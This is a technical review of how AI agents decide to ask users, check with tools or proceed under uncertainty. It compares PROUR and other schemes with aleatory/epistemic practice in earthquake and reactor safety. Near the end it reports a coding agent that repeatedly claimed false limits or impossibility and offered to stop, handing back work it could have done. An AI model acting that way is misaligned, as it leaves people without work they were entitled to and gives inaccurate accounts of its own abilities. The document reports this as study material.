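PROUR completed the most tasks on average and took the fewest steps. The best earlier method tested, which asks the user about unclear requests before planning, completed 23.6% of tasks.

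If the runs were independent, each average would have a standard error of roughly two percentage points. PROUR's lead of almost 11 points over the agent alone is far larger than chance would explain, but chance could explain its lead of two or three points over asking only and over the prompted router. The same order appeared on a newer benchmark, τ³-bench, where PROUR completed 29.0% of tasks, the router 26.3%, asking only 24.8% and the agent alone 17.0%. That makes a small real advantage over those two methods more likely.

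The most informative comparison is the prompted router, a language model that reads the conversation and chooses whether to act, ask or check, without calculating entropy. Its instructions describe asking as the way to get information that only the user has, and checking as the way to get facts from tools, company rules or arithmetic. They don't mention aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, yet the router achieved about three quarters of PROUR's gain over the agent alone.

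PROUR chose the right response more often than the prompted router. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines how often an agent was right when it chose a response with how often it chose that response when it should have. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the three responses, PROUR scored 0.74 on airline conversations and the prompted router 0.54. This large difference in choosing responses produced only a small difference in completed tasks. The quality of the questions mattered at least as much. When the researchers kept PROUR's way of choosing responses but replaced its trained question writer with an untrained model of the same size, the average completion rate fell from 28.2% to 22.5%.

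These results support telling an agent where missing information is likely to be, but they can't show that aleatoric and epistemic are the right categories for dividing uncertainty. The program compares two numbers with two thresholds and would behave the same if someone swapped the numbers' names.

The researchers' labels don't strictly depend on where the agent can get the missing information either. They classified 19,022 steps from earlier conversations and found that 89% of the doubts concerned facts about the world, while 11% concerned what the user wanted. But under their instructions for labelling the 240 steps, a missing order number is epistemic even when the agent has to ask the customer for it, because an order number is a fact and not a preference. If a customer hasn't identified herself, no tool can tell the agent who she is, and an agent following the rule "epistemic, so check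 with a tool" would use a tool when it needed to ask her.

Given the 89%, it is also surprising that asking alone did better on average than checking alone. A likely reason is that the agent can already call tools during its ordinary work, so a separate checking step adds less when the agent would have looked up most of those facts anyway.

PROUR also helped stronger agents. Success rose from 25.2% to 40.3% with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family as the original agent, and from 37.1% to 48.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the best agent still failed more than half of the tasks, and none of the tests used a leading commercial model. A much stronger agent might classify its uncertainty well without help, so PROUR would add little. It might also be so confident in its reading of a request that the five readings would always agree, and PROUR would then never prompt it to ask.

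The thresholds work somewhat less well with a different model. When the researchers used GLM-4-32B, another 32-billion-weight model, as both the agent and the estimator of uncertainty, the best thresholds were 0.20 for asking and 0.08 for checking. At an epistemic score of 0.15, this agent would therefore check with its tools, while the original agent would go ahead. Using the new thresholds instead of the original ones raised GLM-4-32B's success rate from 33.3% to 37.0%.

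### The "aleatoric" part shrank the most

Over the first 16 steps of a task, PROUR's score for total uncertainty fell from 0.58 to 0.11, and its score for the epistemic part fell from 0.26 to 0.08. By subtraction, the aleatoric part fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

| | At the start | After 16 steps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aleatoric" | 0.32 | 0.03 | 91% |
| "Epistemic" | 0.26 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.11 | 81% |

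By the usual definition, learning more can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Here learning reduced it more than any other part of the uncertainty, because the agent could ask the customer what she wanted. Even the remaining 0.03 may not come from chance in the world, since *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* attributes it to randomness in sampling the agent's possible actions.

The paper doesn't present this as a contradiction. It calls the two names "operational source labels", meaning that they are used to direct the program where to look, not to identify what is irreducible. This is consistent, but a reader who knows the words from elsewhere could wrongly conclude, for example, that an agent should accept its "aleatoric" uncertainty or hand the decision to somebody else.

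The agent failed about 72% of the tasks, although its PROUR scores were low by the sixteenth step. The scores measure how much the agent's candidate actions vary, so low final scores don't mean that the agent had learned what it needed. An agent can be consistently wrong, as with the trained copies of a network that agreed about the coin in the drawer.

In tests by Oh and colleagues, falling uncertainty didn't separate success from failure. They ran two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, on simulated shop and telephone-company tasks and averaged standard uncertainty scores over each attempt. The scores' AUC for distinguishing failures from successes ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. On the telephone tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed attempts than late in successful ones.

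### What a larger budget bought

Each of PROUR's uncertainty estimates takes about 30 calls to a language model. To see whether the estimates justified that many calls, the researchers limited the number of estimates per task. Once the agent reached the limit, it continued its ordinary conversation and tool calls without PROUR.

With one estimate per task, the agent completed 18.4% of tasks, barely more than without PROUR. The success rate rose to 21.7% with two estimates, 25.8% with four, 27.2% with eight and 29.4% with sixteen (about 480 model calls). With 32 estimates or no limit, it was 28.2%.

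The extra budget would not hurt an ideal agent, but the paper suggests that a real one keeps collecting redundant or barely relevant evidence after settling the important questions. That is plausible, though a drop of just over one point could also be chance.

Success stops rising with about 70% of tasks still failing, however often the agent estimates its uncertainty. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and the same thresholds and question writer, the failure rate was 52%. Many of the failures that remained on the largest budget therefore came from the weaker agent and not from the tasks, so the level at which success stops rising is not a measure of inherent risk here.

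*EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much an agent's skill matters. The researchers asked agents for the total value of the completed orders for one product in one town, using a sales table whose documentation warned of old codes without listing them. The town, the product and the order status could each be written in any of four ways (the town as "Marlborough" or "MLB", for example), giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible tables, or 6 bits of uncertainty. After every query, the researchers ran the same query on all 64 tables and discarded those that gave a different result. The base-2 logarithm of the number left is the agent's exact remaining uncertainty in bits.

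Suppose an agent searches for "Marlborough" and finds nothing. This rules out only the tables with that spelling, so 48 possible tables remain, or about 5.6 bits of uncertainty. If the agent instead lists all the town names in the table, it sees which spelling the table uses, and 16 possibilities remain, or 4 bits. Three well-chosen queries of this kind identify the table.

Liu and colleagues compared versions of the same models with the same tools and 24-turn limit but different training. The versions trained to work out which query could have produced a given result removed more uncertainty than the others. The number of actions doesn't explain the difference, because among the smaller models, a version trained by copying successful attempts took about as many actions but removed much less uncertainty.

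Every version could make the queries needed to resolve all 6 bits. Residual uncertainty, defined as what remains after the best use of an agent's tools, was therefore zero for all of them. Any uncertainty the agents left unresolved was due to their limited skill in using those tools. A designer who estimates residual uncertainty by watching a weak agent will overestimate it.

### Separate scores for the request and the action

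Matsnev's system replaces aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with two scores, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request is. The agent asks for clarification when the incompleteness score reaches 0.5.

To test this, Matsnev took tasks from a simulated online shop and a simulated household and removed details from half of them. A request for a black leather item lost the words "black" and "leather", and "put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked for clarification on one of these tasks, it received the original request and continued. Five language models, including GPT-5.1, each attempted about 100 tasks in each environment, with the two scores or with a single confidence score.

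Agents asked at better moments with a separate score for the request than with a single confidence score. On the household tasks, the average F1 for asking when details were missing was 0.68 with the separate score, 0.50 with a single score recorded from step to step, and 0.39 with a single score that wasn't recorded. On the shopping tasks, the figures were 0.46, 0.21 and 0.18.

These figures are less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks, which would get an F1 of 0.67 because half of the requests lacked details. The separate score about matched this on the household tasks and fell well short of it on the shopping tasks. Accuracy is a fairer measure, since always asking would score only 50%. The five models averaged 68% accuracy on the household tasks but 49% on the shopping tasks, although one of them, GLM-4.7, reached 72% there.

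Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks. Averaged over the five models and five sets of tasks, the success rate was 28.6% with a single score that the agent didn't remember, 27.8% when it remembered the score, and 27.0% with the two separate scores. These average differences are small, but some individual ones were larger. In one set of tasks, which used copies of real websites, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In attempts that failed only with the two scores, Matsnev found that the agent often wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then reasoned little about its action, which Matsnev calls "capability dilution".

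The effect would matter less for a model that can do more reasoning, or for a system like PROUR that estimates uncertainty in separate calls. But it shows that estimating uncertainty uses part of the agent's budget.

Matsnev also found that a score can predict failed attempts well just by reflecting how long the attempts were. Researchers sometimes compute such a score by multiplying the agent's confidences from every step and adjusting for the number of steps. On the household tasks this gave AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96, but replacing every confidence with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts were longer than successful ones, and the combined score falls as an attempt gets longer even if the confidences are uninformative.

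### Mistakes that become part of the surroundings

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) give "aleatoric" and "epistemic" different meanings from PROUR's. They use aleatoric uncertainty to mean randomness in the agent's environment, which the agent has to cope with. Epistemic uncertainty, in their usage, comes from the agent's own limits, such as faulty reasoning, invented facts or forgetting, and the agent can reduce it by reasoning better or finding outside knowledge.

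They argue that in a long task the two become entangled. Suppose an agent misreads a customer's travel date as 6 July instead of 7 June and writes it in its notes. At first the error is the agent's own, and rereading the message would correct it. Ten steps later, the agent has searched for July flights and compared their prices, and it treats the date as given. In their terms, an internal error has become an "environmental" constraint on the later steps.

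This is the reverse of the concrete beam, whose strength engineers could find out only once the concrete had hardened. In the agent's case only its notes have changed, and the customer's message still gives the date as 7 June. The agent can reduce its uncertainty about the date at any step if something makes it reread the message. The error becomes permanent only when the agent can't go back, for instance after it has bought a non-refundable ticket.

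In their system, the agent states its confidence and concerns with each action, and both stay in its memory. If its confidence is below about 0.9, the agent reconsiders, generates three alternatives that take its concerns into account, and picks the one with the best combination of agreement and confidence. If it is still unsure, it rereads the full history of the task.

Success rose from 63.6% to 74.3% on the household tasks and from 29.3% to 42.9% on the shopping tasks. Most of the improvement came from reconsidering, and remembering the doubts added only about two points on each. Sampling several answers and taking a vote, without using the stated doubts, reached 69.5% and 37.1%.

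Zhang and colleagues report that the system corrected 14.3% of the basic agent's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes. These figures appear to be shares of all tasks, because the difference between them, 10.7 points, is exactly the gain on the household tasks. If so, reconsidering corrected about 39% of the failures and spoiled about 6% of the successes. At those rates, reconsidering raises the chance of success when the risk of failure is above roughly 13%.

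Reconsidering also made the agent more confident when it was wrong. Its confidence often rose more in attempts that failed than in those that succeeded, partly because it had started out more confident in the successful ones. An agent that follows a rule such as "hand over if still unsure" may therefore become too confident to hand over when it most needs help.

The paper defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but its agent reports a single confidence score and responds to low confidence the same way whatever the cause. The gains are evidence that it helps to reconsider when confidence is low, but the experiments don't test whether the agent should respond differently to each kind of uncertainty.

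Oh and colleagues object to adding up uncertainty step by step, because the sum ignores what the agent learns. Suppose a question is ambiguous by one bit and the agent asks what the user meant. The agent can't predict the reply, which adds another bit, so the total rises to two bits even though the reply has resolved the ambiguity. They propose subtracting the information gained whenever the agent consults a user or a tool and bases the action on evidence, and adding uncertainty for all other actions. In the example, the total would then fall to zero.

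A February 2026 draft made this proposal its main subject. The revised paper moves it to an appendix, as a prototype, and gives more space to unsolved problems, one of which affects PROUR directly. An agent may be undecided between two actions because it lacks a fact or because both are equally good, and the paper argues that the uncertainty alone isn't enough to tell which. If two later flights suit the customer equally well, PROUR's epistemic score will be high and the agent will look for a fact to decide between them, although none exists.

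### One request under five schemes

The schemes differ most clearly when applied to the same case. The customer has said "move me to a later flight", and the agent doesn't know how much later she means, whether her fare allows changes, or whether seats are really unavailable, since it has just searched and found none but the search tool sometimes fails. The table applies each scheme's definitions to these three doubts.

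| Scheme | What "later" means | Whether her fare allows changes | Whether the seat search worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* | Aleatoric, so ask her | Epistemic, so check with tools | Epistemic, so check with tools |
| Matsnev | Request uncertainty, so ask her | Lower confidence in the action, so proceed with care | Lower confidence in the action, so proceed with care |
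| Zhang and colleagues | No clear place | Epistemic, so reconsider | Aleatoric, so cope with it |
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertainty in the request, which a question reduces | Uncertainty about the action, which a lookup reduces | Uncertainty in what the tool returns |
| Lin and colleagues | Aleatoric, so ask her | Epistemic, so look it up or defer | Tool uncertainty, so repeat or check elsewhere |

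The schemes agree more on how the agent should respond than on what to call each kind of uncertainty. Every scheme with a specific response to the unclear request has the agent ask the customer, and none has it ask her about the fare rules. But the doubt about the seat search is epistemic in one scheme, aleatoric in another and neither in the rest. If a designer copied a rule such as "cope with aleatoric uncertainty" from one paper into a system that used another paper's labels, the agent would guess what the customer meant instead of asking her.

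Lin and colleagues list the most sources of uncertainty. Besides aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, they include unreliable tools and environments, uncertainty that accumulates over a task, and uncertainty that agents pass to one another. They recommend replanning or backtracking when an early error affects later steps, and weighing each claim, arbitrating or recording dissent when agents agree only because they share the same faults.

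They admit that tool noise and accumulated uncertainty don't fit neatly into the aleatoric and epistemic categories. For example, if the agent wrongly assumes that "later" means the same evening and then spends eight steps on evening flights, the problem at the end began with an ambiguous request.

Accumulation still needs separate attention, because an agent's steps may not succeed or fail independently, just as the two cables from one batch may not. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that must both succeed, each with a 50% chance. If both succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the task has a 50% chance of success instead of the 25% it would have if the steps were independent. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the chance is zero. An agent can therefore judge the chance of each step correctly and still misjudge the task, whether it calls the uncertainty at each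 step aleatoric or epistemic.

It is also uncertain whether the later flight will leave on time. This is the closest thing in the example to inherent outcome risk, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about how agents handle it. If the agent is sure which flight to book, both of PROUR's scores are zero and the agent goes ahead, however likely a delay is. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a delay is environmental randomness, but their agent's only response to low confidence is to reconsider. Lin and colleagues recommend asking for clarification in response to aleatoric uncertainty, but the customer doesn't know whether the plane will be late.

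None of these experiments has an agent hand a decision to a person because the remaining risk is due to chance, so none tests the version of the type-based deferral rule that a designer worried about inherent risk would want. The experiments also don't count the simulated customers' time as a loss. A test of the rule would need to count a person's time and record whether that person could do anything about the risk, because the comparison of expected losses depends on both.

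## Observed practice in earthquake and reactor safety, and in deployed AI agents

Engineers have used the two labels for much longer than designers of AI agents have in decisions that affect safety and money, above all about how strong a nuclear plant must be.

### Why earthquake analysts separate the two kinds

A seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. In the 1980s two large teams did this for nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their average estimates differed significantly at most sites, and nobody fully explained why. The studies' funders and the US Department of Energy then set up a committee of seven experts. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), attributes such disagreements to differences in procedure rather than technical differences.

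They told analysts to deal with both kinds of uncertainty in every study and called any study that didn't "inadequate". They defined the two kinds in the usual way, except that they counted uncertainty as aleatory if nobody could reduce it "for all practical purposes". They imagined an analyst with thousands of years of recordings from one site. Her epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero, but she still couldn't forecast the strongest shaking in the coming year. They also admitted that the division is "somewhat arbitrary", since a more elaborate model might reduce some of what they called aleatory.

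The two kinds of uncertainty enter the calculation at different stages. The aleatory part describes how often earthquakes of each size occur, how far from the site they start, and how much the shaking varies between earthquakes of the same size and distance. Together these give a hazard curve, which shows how often shaking exceeds each level. The epistemic part is a set of rival models and parameter values, which experts weight by how plausible they find them. Each combination gives its own hazard curve. In one of the committee's examples, experts give 40% weight to a rate of one event in 100 years and 60% to one in 1,000 years. The chance of at least one event in fifty years is 39% at the first rate and 5% at the second, and the weighted average is 19%.

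The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the report because its rules require studies of nuclear sites to address uncertainty about the earthquake that a plant must withstand. Half of the thirty site studies that Douglas and Aldama-Bustos compare followed the committee's guidelines.

### How scatter turned into facts about places

Few sites have many recordings of strong earthquakes, so seismologists traditionally pooled recordings from similar regions around the world. They treated differences between places as if they were chance variation at a single place, which they call the ergodic assumption. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021), in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*, explain that as instruments multiplied, it became clear that many of these differences repeat. For example, the ground under one station may amplify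 every earthquake. Newer models therefore add terms for the source, the path and the site:

ln(shaking) = average for the size and distance + source term + path term + site term + remaining scatter

The scatter that the new terms explain is no longer aleatory. Uncertainty about a term's value is epistemic, and recordings from the right place reduce it.

Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and Kuehn (2021), in *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California*, fitted a non-ergodic model to 8,916 recordings from 188 earthquakes. Its aleatory standard deviation was about 30–40% smaller than that of the older model they started from. They report that in earlier work, site terms alone removed about 30% of the aleatory variance, and all three kinds of term together removed 60–70%. The pattern was similar in *Repeatable source, site, and path effects on the standard deviation*, a study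 of 64 Taiwanese earthquakes, where the standard deviation was 9–14% smaller for a single site and 39–47% smaller for a single path.

A simplified example shows why this matters for rare, strong shaking. Suppose a fault produces a large earthquake once in 100 years on average, and the older model predicts typical shaking of 0.2 g at a site (g is the acceleration due to gravity). The standard deviation is a factor of two, so about one in 44 of these earthquakes causes shaking above 0.8 g at the site. Now suppose a newer model reduces the logarithmic standard deviation by 40%.

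| Model and local recordings | Typical shaking | How often shaking exceeds 0.8 g |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.2 g | Once in 4,400 years |
| Newer model, recordings show an average site | 0.2 g | Once in 230,000 years |
| Newer model, recordings show a site that shakes twice as hard | 0.4 g | Once in 2,100 years |
| Newer model, no local recordings | Unknown, with a median of 0.2 g | Once in 4,400 years on average |

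In the last row the analyst has only moved uncertainty from one category to the other, so she now has a wide range of possible curves whose average is the old answer. Kuehn, Abrahamson and Walling (2018), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis in California Using Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion Prediction Equations*, found this pattern at real sites where data were sparse. The average hazard there stayed the same and the epistemic range grew considerably, whereas the hazard itself changed at sites with abundant data. Abrahamson, Al Atik and Bozorgnia (2020), in *Use of Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion Models for the National Hazard Maps*, report that in trial applications to California the shaking expected once in 2,500 years could rise or fall by a factor of two.

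Better fits to past earthquakes don't guarantee better forecasts, so a test on unseen earthquakes is stronger evidence. Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations*, ran such a test on simulated earthquakes around Los Angeles. They trained their model on 4,179 scenarios, and its error on as many new ones was 32–38% lower than an older model's. With only 400 training scenarios, the error was still 30–37% lower. Most of the remaining error came from how each fault slipped, which the simulation sets at random.

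Zhao and colleagues call this slip variability irreducible within their framework. But once some stations have recorded an earthquake, the model can infer part of its effect at places between them, which lowers the smallest achievable error from 0.34 to 0.26 on the logarithmic scale. These recordings come too late for designing a building, but they could help in deciding where to send repair crews. Zhao and colleagues also use "aleatory" for a second component, which they say a perfect model would in principle reduce to zero.

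Recordings can therefore show that a difference between places repeats, and how much including it improves a model's predictions. They can't show that the remaining scatter is pure chance, because somebody may later find another repeating pattern in it.

Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization*, attribute aleatory variability mainly to physical behaviour that a model leaves out. A simple model leaves out more than a complex one, so it has more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty. Some scientists infer from this that the distinction is arbitrary, but Liou and Abrahamson (2023) reply in *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* that no ambiguity remains once someone has chosen how simple the model should be.

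Clearly labelled uncertainty estimates can still mislead. In *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, Liou and Abrahamson (2024) warn that the true hazard at a site will generally lie outside the epistemic range of a simple model. In the table, for example, an analyst using the older model could be confident in her estimate of once in 4,400 years when the true figure for her site is once in 2,100 or once in 230,000.

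### When moving a label changes a decision

Reclassifying uncertainty without learning anything leaves the average hazard unchanged but changes the other curves in the family, including the median, as the panel that reviewed the committee's advice pointed out in *Treatment of Uncertainty*. For the experts who give 40% to one event in 100 years and 60% to one in 1,000, the average rate is about one in 220 years and the median is one in 1,000. If a regulator requires a median rarer than one in 500 years, the site passes. Another analyst, whose model treats the same difference as chance, would have a single curve at one in 220 years, and the site would fail.

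The panel argued that decisions should usually rest on the average. A rational person would bet the same way on a coin before and after the toss, as long as nobody had seen the result. The panel made an exception for projects during which the estimate is likely to change. Suppose that strengthening a plant costs 1 during construction and 10 afterwards, and that there is a 20% chance that new research will push the estimated hazard above the legal limit. Leaving the plant as designed then has an expected cost of 2, so strengthening it now is cheaper. If no new research is likely, the owner can leave the plant as designed. The owner therefore needs to know how much uncertainty research will resolve during the plant's lifetime, which may be only part of the epistemic uncertainty.

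Reactor engineers have also found the labels hard to apply. Budnitz and colleagues describe a study in which experts judged the pressure at which the Peach Bottom 2 reactor's containment building would fail. The experts gave probabilities for five pressures, as if one of them were the true value. They debated whether the pressure might also vary by chance, decided that such variation was generally small, and left it out. Including it would have required them to estimate how often the building would fail at each pressure and how unsure they were of those frequencies.

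In a 2012 study for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Unwin and colleagues tested whether it matters which uncertainties are labelled aleatory and which epistemic. They modelled a weld on a pipe that leads to a reactor's pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Their model estimates when a crack starts, how fast it grows, and what pressure would burst the weld after 60 years of use. It has twelve main uncertain inputs. One case treated all twelve as aleatory, another treated all twelve as epistemic, and five more mixed the labels. Each input kept the same probability distribution across these seven cases, so only the labels differed. An eighth case gave two of the inputs both kinds of uncertainty.

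For each case, Unwin and colleagues drew 3,000 sets of epistemic inputs, and 3,000 sets of aleatory inputs for each of those. When they pooled all nine million burst pressures, the cases gave practically identical results. They then averaged over the aleatory draws within each epistemic set to get 3,000 averages. A cautious decision-maker might rely on the level that the average has a 95% chance of exceeding. This level varied between cases by more than 30 megapascals, which is about twice the reactor's operating pressure. The results depended mostly on whether they labelled residual stress, the stress that welding leaves in the metal, aleatory or epistemic.

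A simplified weld shows how this happens. Suppose it bursts at 60 megapascals if its residual stress is low and at 20 if it is high. The two are equally likely, however the analyst classifies the stress. If she treats the stress as aleatory, she averages over it and gets 40, with no doubt about that average. If she treats it as epistemic, the average is either 60 or 20, so the cautious figure is 20.

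Unwin and colleagues conclude that the lessons from such models are unlikely to hold in general when aleatory and epistemic uncertainties are relabelled, so anyone who believes the distinction is real needs a better basis for assigning the labels. A conference version, *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2013), repeats the point. Their evidence comes from a single weld model, with assumed ranges of ±10% for several inputs, and from hypothetical decision rules. It shows that relabelling can change a decision if the decision-maker uses a measure that treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

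It can't show which label is correct. For one weld, the pooled result already gives the chance of bursting at any pressure. For a plant with many welds, the engineer also needs to know whether their residual stresses tend to be high together, like the two cables from one batch. Measuring several welds would tell her that, whichever label she used. According to *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, engineers still often mix the two kinds in their calculations, even though the theory is well understood.

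### Why deployed agents stop to ask

Developers of AI agents have begun to publish records of when their agents stop. In 2026 Anthropic reported on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's table of the most common reasons Claude stopped.

| Recorded reason for stopping | Share | Closest of the three usual reasons |
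|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Ambiguity, if the choice depends on the user's preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Missing knowledge |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Ambiguity |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | None, because the agent lacks access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | None, because the agent lacks permission |

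Ambiguity and missing knowledge account for up to 69% of the stops, and access and permission account for another 23%. None of the five reasons is inherent outcome risk, but such risk may still have played a part. Claude might ask before deleting an old database because the user may not have authorised the deletion or because the new database may still fail, and the table would list both cases under approval. Similarly, when Claude offers two approaches, the choice may be between a quick fix that might break something and a slow one that won't.

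Lack of time isn't among Claude's reasons either, but it is among people's reasons for interrupting Claude. According to Anthropic's figures in Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, people supplied missing technical context in 32% of interruptions, and Claude seemed stuck or slow in 17%. Cosmic, also citing Anthropic's figures, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

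Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides the gaps in an agent's knowledge during a task into those it can fill by its own research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. It sorts them by who can supply the answer, as do the labels "the user knows" and "a tool can find out", and has no category for chance.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions, sorts the sessions by how the user behaves, and one type of user gives vague requests and leaves decisions to the agent. A vague request is therefore not always a reason to ask, because the user may not care about the details. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses examples from the same collection to train a program that watches a coding agent and judges when the agent needs help. The paper treats the agent's questions as signs that it lacked information, authorisation or knowledge of the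 user's preference, again without a category for chance. It reports that such pauses are rare in standard records of coding agents. The researchers also dropped questions that the agent didn't need to ask in order to continue, so the examples are a selection.

*AgentLogs* (2026), which gathers logs of agents at work on the code-sharing site GitHub, points out that SWE-chat covers only developers who installed a logging tool and saved its records. This limits SWE-chat to a few hundred projects and favours sessions that went well. It may be missing sessions where an agent gave up because a risk seemed unavoidable.

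*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses a smaller record, of sessions in which a coding agent tried to speed up programs for graphics chips. The agent asked people 35 structured questions, and 24 of them offered to stop or accept the current state. It asserted 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible. Every large improvement came after a person questioned such a limit or pointed the agent at a different part of the system. In no case did the person supply a fact that the agent lacked, and the agent could already have made the measurements that led to each improvement.

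This is one project, and the paper doesn't give the number of wrong assertions among the 126. Still, it is a practical example of the weakness in Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, which relies on what the modeller foresees. This agent often failed to foresee possible improvements. If it had followed a rule to hand over whatever it considered irreducible, it would have handed over work it could have done itself.

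### Labels that last for years and labels that last for minutes

The 1997 committee wanted a hazard study to stay valid for five to ten years, and analysts needed decades of recordings to replace much of the scatter with terms for particular places. An agent's situation changes much faster. In the database migration, postponing the deadline by an hour let the agent find the hidden conflict, so a list of risks sorted by type could be out of date the same evening.

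Earthquake analysts also can't change how often a fault slips, though they can recommend a stronger building. An agent can often change the event itself, for example by choosing another evening or asking a technician to leave the router alone. Analysts mostly use the labels to report what they don't know and to decide what to study next, whereas a type-based deferral rule would use them to decide who acts. Long use of the labels in engineering is therefore weak evidence that they would work for deferral.

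Designers of AI agents can check the aleatoric and epistemic labels against results by running the same task again with another tool or ten more minutes and seeing whether the agent still fails as often. Earthquake engineers can't do this for rare shaking, because nobody can wait 2,500 years to find out whether an estimate was right.

None of the published records of deployed agents separates inherent risk from lack of time or permission. That would require recording, each time an agent stopped, how much time and which tools it had left, whether it was allowed to continue, and whether the person it asked had knowledge or abilities that it lacked.
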